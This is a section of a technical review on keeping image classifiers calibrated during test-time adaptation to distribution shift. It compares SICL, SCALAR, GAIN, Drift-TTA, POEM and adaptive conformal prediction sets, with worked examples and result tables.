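### Agreement between altered copies

Nam and colleagues compared what earlier calibration methods need and how they work, and found that few suit a stream. A single temperature becomes outdated as the network changes after every batch, and it applies the same correction to clear and blurred pictures. Temperature scaling on the source and TransCal also need source data, PseudoCal needs a new fit each time, and a deep ensemble needs several networks. Monte Carlo dropout avoids all these problems and gives each input its own confidence. But Nam and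 colleagues argue that randomly switching off units destroys information about what a picture contains, so the variation between runs is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right.

Their own method, Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL), alters the style of a picture and leaves its content alone. Style covers properties such as colour and contrast. In the first layer of an image network, these largely determine the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the positions in the picture. SICL gives the channel a slightly different mean and standard deviation:

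altered value = σ′ × (value − μ) ÷ σ + μ′,

where μ′ and σ′ are μ and σ plus random noise. It makes 20 such copies and runs each through the rest of the network. The share of copies that get the same class as the original picture is the initial confidence.

A collapsed network gives every copy the same class, so this procedure would give it full confidence. SICL therefore makes more copies in which noise damages the content, and multiplies the initial confidence by the share of damaged copies that get a different class. If 18 of the 20 style copies and 2 of the 20 damaged copies keep the original class, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a collapsed network, the confidence is 1 × 0 = 0, which is close to its accuracy when there are many classes. The correction can lower the confidence of correct predictions too. If a picture is so clear that 8 of its 20 damaged copies keep the right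 class, its confidence can't exceed 0.6.

SICL assumes that style is irrelevant to the label, which is reasonable for cars and bicycles but less so for skin, where inflammation may show mainly as a change of colour. It also shares a weakness with PseudoCal, because a prediction can stay the same under every change of style and still be wrong. SICL needs nothing from training except the network, but it does need several inputs at a time because it sets the size of the noise from how much the channel means vary within the current batch.

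The tests combined SICL with five methods of test-time adaptation, including Tent and EATA, on ResNets and vision transformers at the strongest level of corruption. The "fixed" stream has one kind of corruption throughout, while the "changing" stream switches between kinds at varying intervals. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

| Stream and data | Temperature scaling on the source | Monte Carlo dropout | TransCal | PseudoCal | SICL |
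|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 44.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Fixed, CIFAR-100 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 22.6 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Fixed, ImageNet | 17.4 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Changing, CIFAR-10 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| Changing, CIFAR-100 | 44.4 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Changing, ImageNet | 15.4 | 14.9 | 18.6 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 combinations of stream, data, network and adaptation method. Nam and colleagues report that it lowers error by 13 percentage points, but that figure is an average over all four competing methods, and TransCal's very large errors inflate it. Compared with Monte Carlo dropout or PseudoCal, SICL lowers error by about 7 points on average, or roughly half.

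TransCal can calibrate very badly outside its intended setting. With Tent and a 50-layer ResNet on the fixed CIFAR-10 stream, accuracy was 77.1% and TransCal's ECE was 56.7%. At that accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 22.9 points of the ECE, so TransCal must have made the network severely underconfident, with an average confidence of about 20%.

Some of the ImageNet figures for temperature scaling are probably copying errors, because ten of the twelve individual results are identical to the decimal in the fixed and changing streams even though the accuracies differ. The main comparison also leaves out the adapted networks without calibration, so it doesn't show how much of the original error SICL removes.

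### Keeping the network from collapsing

SICL calibrates whatever network the adaptation produces. Amar and Lindenbaum's SCALAR, which is added to existing methods, instead changes the adaptation to stop the network from drifting towards a few classes. Its main version uses two copies of the network, a "teacher" that produces pseudo-labels and a "student" that trains on them. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

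SCALAR keeps the teacher's last 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that each class gets about the same total probability. Suppose there are two classes, and the last four predictions give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The totals are then 3.0 for A and 1.0 for B, while equal totals would be 2.0 each. SCALAR multiplies the probabilities of A by 2/3 and those of B by 2, then rescales each pair to add up to 1. The probabilities of A become 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33, which total 2.09. A few more rounds bring the total closer to 2. The student trains partly on these balanced values, so training can't keep amplifying a small excess of A.

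If all four pictures really belonged to class A, two of the new pseudo-labels would be wrong. SCALAR can introduce such errors in order to stabilise adaptation, and whether it lowers the overall error rate depends on how unstable the adaptation is without it. Amar and Lindenbaum tested it on ImageNet streams in which 50 classes supplied about 84% of the pictures and the dominant classes changed with each kind of corruption. SCALAR lowered the average error rate from 86.8% to 48.1% with fast adaptation, but raised it from 47.5% to 49.1% with slow adaptation, which was already stable.

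The only published calibration result for SCALAR is for fast adaptation. Averaged over three runs of a vision transformer, SCALAR reduced the ECE from 0.73 to 0.07 and the negative log-likelihood from 13.37 to 2.15. But the network without SCALAR had collapsed in two of the three runs. Its accuracy was about 13%, so its average confidence must have been near 0.86. Giving each of the thousand classes an equal probability would have produced a negative log-likelihood of 6.9, about half that of the network without SCALAR. The result is good evidence that preventing collapse prevents the extreme overconfidence that comes with it, but it doesn't show whether SCALAR improves the calibration of a network that is adapting normally.

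SCALAR takes no data from training, and on ImageNet it added only 10 megabytes of memory. Amar and Lindenbaum also propose a way to watch for collapse without labels. They average the recent predicted probabilities and calculate

effective number of classes = exp(entropy of the average prediction).

The number is 1,000 if the network uses 1,000 classes equally, and 4 if it uses only 4 equally. In the tests, the error rate tended to rise as the number fell. The number can also fall when nothing is wrong, for example when a car enters a motorway and meets fewer kinds of object.

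### Correcting a frozen network

A network whose weights never change can't collapse, but the information gathered from the stream can still be misleading. In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the network frozen and corrected its predictions with running statistics of the stream. Their method, GAIN, assumes that the features of each class cluster around a centre and that a shift moves the centres.

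Each centre starts at a source prototype, which is the row of weights for that class in the network's last layer. GAIN therefore needs no source data, because any trained classifier with such a layer already contains the prototypes. The prototype counts as three examples, and each new input moves each class's centre towards the input's features in proportion to how probable that class is. If a prototype has a value of 2 on some feature, and later inputs with a total weight of three examples have a value of 4, the centre is (3 × 2 + 3 × 4) ÷ 6 = 3.

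For the next input, GAIN has two sets of class probabilities: those of the frozen network, s, and those implied by the distances to the current centres, q. It combines them as

final probability ∝ s^(1 − λ) × q^λ,

where λ lies between 0 (keep the network's prediction) and 1 (replace it). To choose λ, GAIN calculates a more cautious version of q that allows for uncertainty about the centres, especially those of classes with few examples so far. It then picks the λ that would give the best expected log-likelihood if the cautious version were right.

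Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the centres give 0.2 and 0.8, and the cautious version gives 0.4 and 0.6. The best λ is 0.45, which makes the final probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. If the cautious version had given 0.6 and 0.4, the best λ would have been 0, leaving the network's prediction unchanged.

The main test ran a vision transformer on ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, without resetting the model between them. REM is a later refinement of entropy minimisation. DOTA also estimates each class's distribution from the stream, but uses the estimate directly as its prediction.

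| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 44.2 | 5.4 |
| Tent | 49.0 | 12.8 |
| REM | 60.8 | 8.5 |
| DOTA | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| GAIN | 61.9 | 6.0 |

GAIN raised accuracy by 17.7 points, while average ECE worsened by 0.6 points. The frozen network was already fairly well calibrated, and keeping confidence close to accuracy through such a large gain is an achievement. DOTA was badly overconfident. On images blurred as if through frosted glass, its accuracy was 38.0% and its ECE was 55.5%, which implies an average confidence of about 94%.

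Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 60.7% for a competing method, ROID, but this ECE is probably an artefact. These figures imply an average confidence of about 0.1%, the lowest possible with a thousand classes. They calculated ECE from the final outputs of each method's published code, and ROID's outputs may not have been on the scale the calculation assumes.

GAIN's accuracy and calibration also stayed stable over time. When the 15 corruptions repeated ten times, accuracy stayed between 61.9% and 62.6% and the ECE stayed around 6.5%. With corruptions that recurred at irregular intervals, the ECE was 6.2%. Choosing λ for each input improved calibration. Always replacing the network's prediction gave an ECE of 11.2%, and a fixed λ of 0.5 gave 8.9%. Calibration was worse when pictures arrived one at a time, with an ECE of 11.4%, compared with 6.3% for batches of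 16.

GAIN doesn't tie confidence to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates a correction using its own model of the features, so the gain it calculates isn't a lower bound on the true gain. Its good ECE is an experimental result on corrupted and artificially altered images, and a shift that moves one class's features towards another class's centre could make GAIN confidently wrong.

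### Corrections learned before the stream begins

A developer who can guess the kinds of corruption can prepare for them. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) measured a picture's average features after each layer of the network, and found that stronger corruption moves them further from those of the clean picture. Their method, Drift-TTA, inserts small adapters into the frozen network. It trains them on corrupted pictures to make each layer's features and the final scores match what the frozen network computes for the clean versions.

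This method needs more at training time than GAIN or SICL. It uses 2,000 unlabelled clean images for the CIFAR sets or 3,000 for ImageNet, and programs that produce the corruptions. A variant for developers without clean images takes corrupted ones, corrupts them further, and trains the adapters to undo the extra corruption.

During deployment, the adapters can stay fixed. Alternatively, an online version gives each adapter a gate, a single number that sets the strength of its correction, and tunes the gates on each batch by minimising entropy. The gates return to their starting values after every batch, so a mistake on one batch can't affect the next, but the method also can't use what it learned from earlier batches.

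Sabour and colleagues trained a single set of adapters on the 15 standard corruptions and tested it on four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The adapters raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.4% on ImageNet and from 68.9% to 83.4% on CIFAR-100. PEA, a competing method that aligns features without such training, reached 67.6% on ImageNet. Sabour and colleagues report only accuracy for these four corruptions.

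The calibration results come from a different test, which trains adapters on 14 corruptions and measures ECE on the fifteenth, leaving out each corruption in turn. The next table gives average ECE in per cent for adapters trained with clean images. CLIP is a network that classifies images by matching them to text. The comparison method is PEA for the vision transformer and BITTA for CLIP. BITTA relies partly on entropy.

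| Network and data | No adaptation | Rival | Adapters fixed | Adapters with tuned gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 13.51 | 11.44 | 11.72 | 8.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 10.10 | 18.00 | 8.47 | 8.06 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 11.54 | 33.44 | 17.82 | 13.03 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 4.87 | 13.58 | 3.33 | 3.53 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 6.30 | 14.70 | 10.33 | 5.01 |
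| CLIP, ImageNet | 4.12 | 18.04 | 4.51 | 12.89 |

Sabour and colleagues emphasise Drift-TTA's large improvement over its rivals, but they use the better of its two versions in each comparison, and a user without labels can't tell which that is. Compared with no adaptation, Drift-TTA improves calibration on the CIFAR sets if the user picks the right version. On ImageNet, both versions in the table are worse calibrated than the unadapted network. The variant trained without clean images did better there with CLIP, with an ECE of 3.14% for fixed adapters. All the results come from a single run.

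Minimising entropy over the gates lowered the ECE of the vision transformers but nearly tripled CLIP's on ImageNet. The vision transformers probably benefited from higher confidence because they were underconfident. On foggy ImageNet pictures, the unadapted vision transformer was right 65.7% of the time and had an ECE of 48.1%, while overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 34.3%.

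### Betting against the source entropies

Tent has no natural stopping point, because lower entropy always means a lower loss. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduced POEM, which instead adjusts the network until the entropies of its predictions have the same distribution on the stream as they had on the source data.

Before deployment, POEM runs the network on held-out source inputs and stores the entropy of each prediction. This requires no labels, and ten thousand entropies take about 40 kilobytes, so developers can ship them with the network. For each new input, POEM calculates u, the share of stored entropies that are no higher than the new one. Values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the stream resembles the source, but high values are more common if the inputs have become harder.

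POEM tests for such a change by betting. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

b = 1 + ε × (u − 0.5),

where ε is the stake, chosen before the input arrives. A positive stake wins when entropy is high and a negative one when it is low. The stake begins at 0, rises after high entropies and falls after low ones. With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4, and fourteen such inputs in a row would multiply it by about 111.

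The stake also determines how to change the network. POEM converts u to a new rank,

ũ = u − (ε ÷ 2) × u × (1 − u),

and looks up the stored entropy at that rank. It then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to move the input's entropy towards that value. With ε = 1, an input at the 90th percentile of the source entropies gets a target at about the 86th, and one at the 50th gets a target at about the 38th. With ε = −1, the median input gets a target at about the 63rd percentile, so POEM can raise entropy as well as lower it. If ε is 0, the target equals the current entropy and the network doesn't change. This is the protection in the paper's title: without evidence of a shift, there is almost no adaptation.

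ũ is the area under b from 0 to u. If the values of u on the stream have density b, the new ranks are uniform, as they would be on the source.

The betting method limits the probability of a false alarm. If u is uniform regardless of what came before, the average of b is 1 for any stake, so no betting strategy increases wealth on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the stream. A developer can check the wealth after every input without increasing the risk of a false alarm, which isn't true of ordinary significance tests.

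A video stream can violate this condition even when the stream as a whole matches the source. Successive frames have similar entropies, so u is predictable from the previous frame and wealth can grow. The stored entropies are only a sample of the source, and they come from the original network. Once POEM has changed the weights, the adapted network's entropies may differ from the stored ones even on source inputs, so the guarantee holds exactly only for a monitor that does not change the network.

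The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy or calibration. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.9 on source inputs and gets 90% of them right, but gets only 60% right in a foggy stream. If adaptation restores the accuracy, it should also restore the old entropies. If the fog has hidden the objects and accuracy stays at 60%, entropy should be higher than before, but POEM lowers it to the old level and leaves the network overconfident by about 0.3. Other shifts don't change entropy, so the test can't detect them. In the example of easy and hard pictures, every picture has a confidence of 0.9 and therefore the same entropy, so accuracy can fall from 0.82 to 0.58 while the entropies stay the same.

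### When labels arrive after the prediction

In some applications, the correct answer becomes known soon after the prediction. A website's operator learns within minutes whether a visitor clicked on an advertisement, and a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) used these labels to obtain a guarantee that holds for any stream.

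The guarantee concerns prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the right one, such as "healthy or pneumonia". Coverage is the share of sets that do contain it. Conformal prediction, the standard way to build such sets, scores each label by how poorly it fits the input, for example by 1 minus its predicted probability. It calculates the scores of the correct labels on held-out examples and sets a threshold that 90% of them do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than this threshold. Coverage is at least 90% if new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but it may be lower after a shift.

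Gibbs and Candès adjust the threshold after every answer. Let α be the desired share of misses, here 0.10, and let αₜ be the value used to set the threshold at step t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it slightly.

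If the held-out scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least αₜ. This example uses γ = 0.05 and starts at α₁ = 0.10.

1. The first patient has probabilities of 0.70 for healthy, 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.05 for a tumour. The set is "healthy or pneumonia". The patient turns out to be healthy, so α₂ = 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.105.
2. The second has probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, so the set contains only "healthy". The patient has a tumour, so α₃ = 0.105 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.060.
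3. The third has the same probabilities as the second, but with the lower threshold the set now contains all three labels. The patient has pneumonia, so α₄ = 0.060 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.065.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α at step T + 1) ÷ (γ × T).

When αₜ reaches 0 or less, the set contains every label and can't miss. When it reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and must miss. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the last term shrinks as T grows. With the numbers above, the miss rate is within 19 ÷ T of 10%, so after a thousand patients it lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. This bound holds without assuming covariate shift or anything else about where the patients come from, even if an adversary chooses each label after seeing the set.

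A step size of γ = 0.005 makes the threshold steadier, but after a thousand patients the guarantee allows a deviation of 0.18. Late labels weaken the method in practice because the threshold reflects conditions at the time of the last known label, which may be years ago for deaths from prostate cancer.

Long-run coverage is a weaker property than calibrated confidence. Suppose half the sets contain a single label, which is correct 80% of the time, and the other half contain every label and so are always right. Coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target, but a doctor who reads a single-label set as 90% certain is overconfident by ten points. A method could also reach 90% by including every label in 90% of its sets and leaving the rest empty. The update rule controls one average over time and doesn't correct the network's probabilities.

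### Prediction sets without labels

The same rule can run without labels if it uses an estimate in place of errₜ, such as the total probability the network gives to labels outside the set. The same algebra then applies to the estimated misses, so the real miss rate differs from 10% by the average error of the estimates. This works if the network's probabilities are already calibrated for its sets on average, which is close to what the user wanted to achieve.

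The easy and hard pictures show what happens otherwise. With two classes and a confidence of 0.9 on every picture, a set that contains only the predicted class has an estimated miss rate of 0.10. This equals the desired rate, so αₜ never changes, even if 80% of the stream is hard, which makes the real miss rate 0.42.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses importance weighting to guarantee coverage without target labels. It weights the held-out scores by the density ratio before choosing the threshold. In the example, the predicted class is right on 58% of the weighted examples, so a prediction set must include both classes to reach 90% coverage, which is correct but not very informative. The guarantee requires the familiar assumptions of covariate shift, exact density ratios and a source that covers the target. It also applies to only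 one fixed target distribution, so on a stream the weights go out of date, as they do in the 2020 methods.
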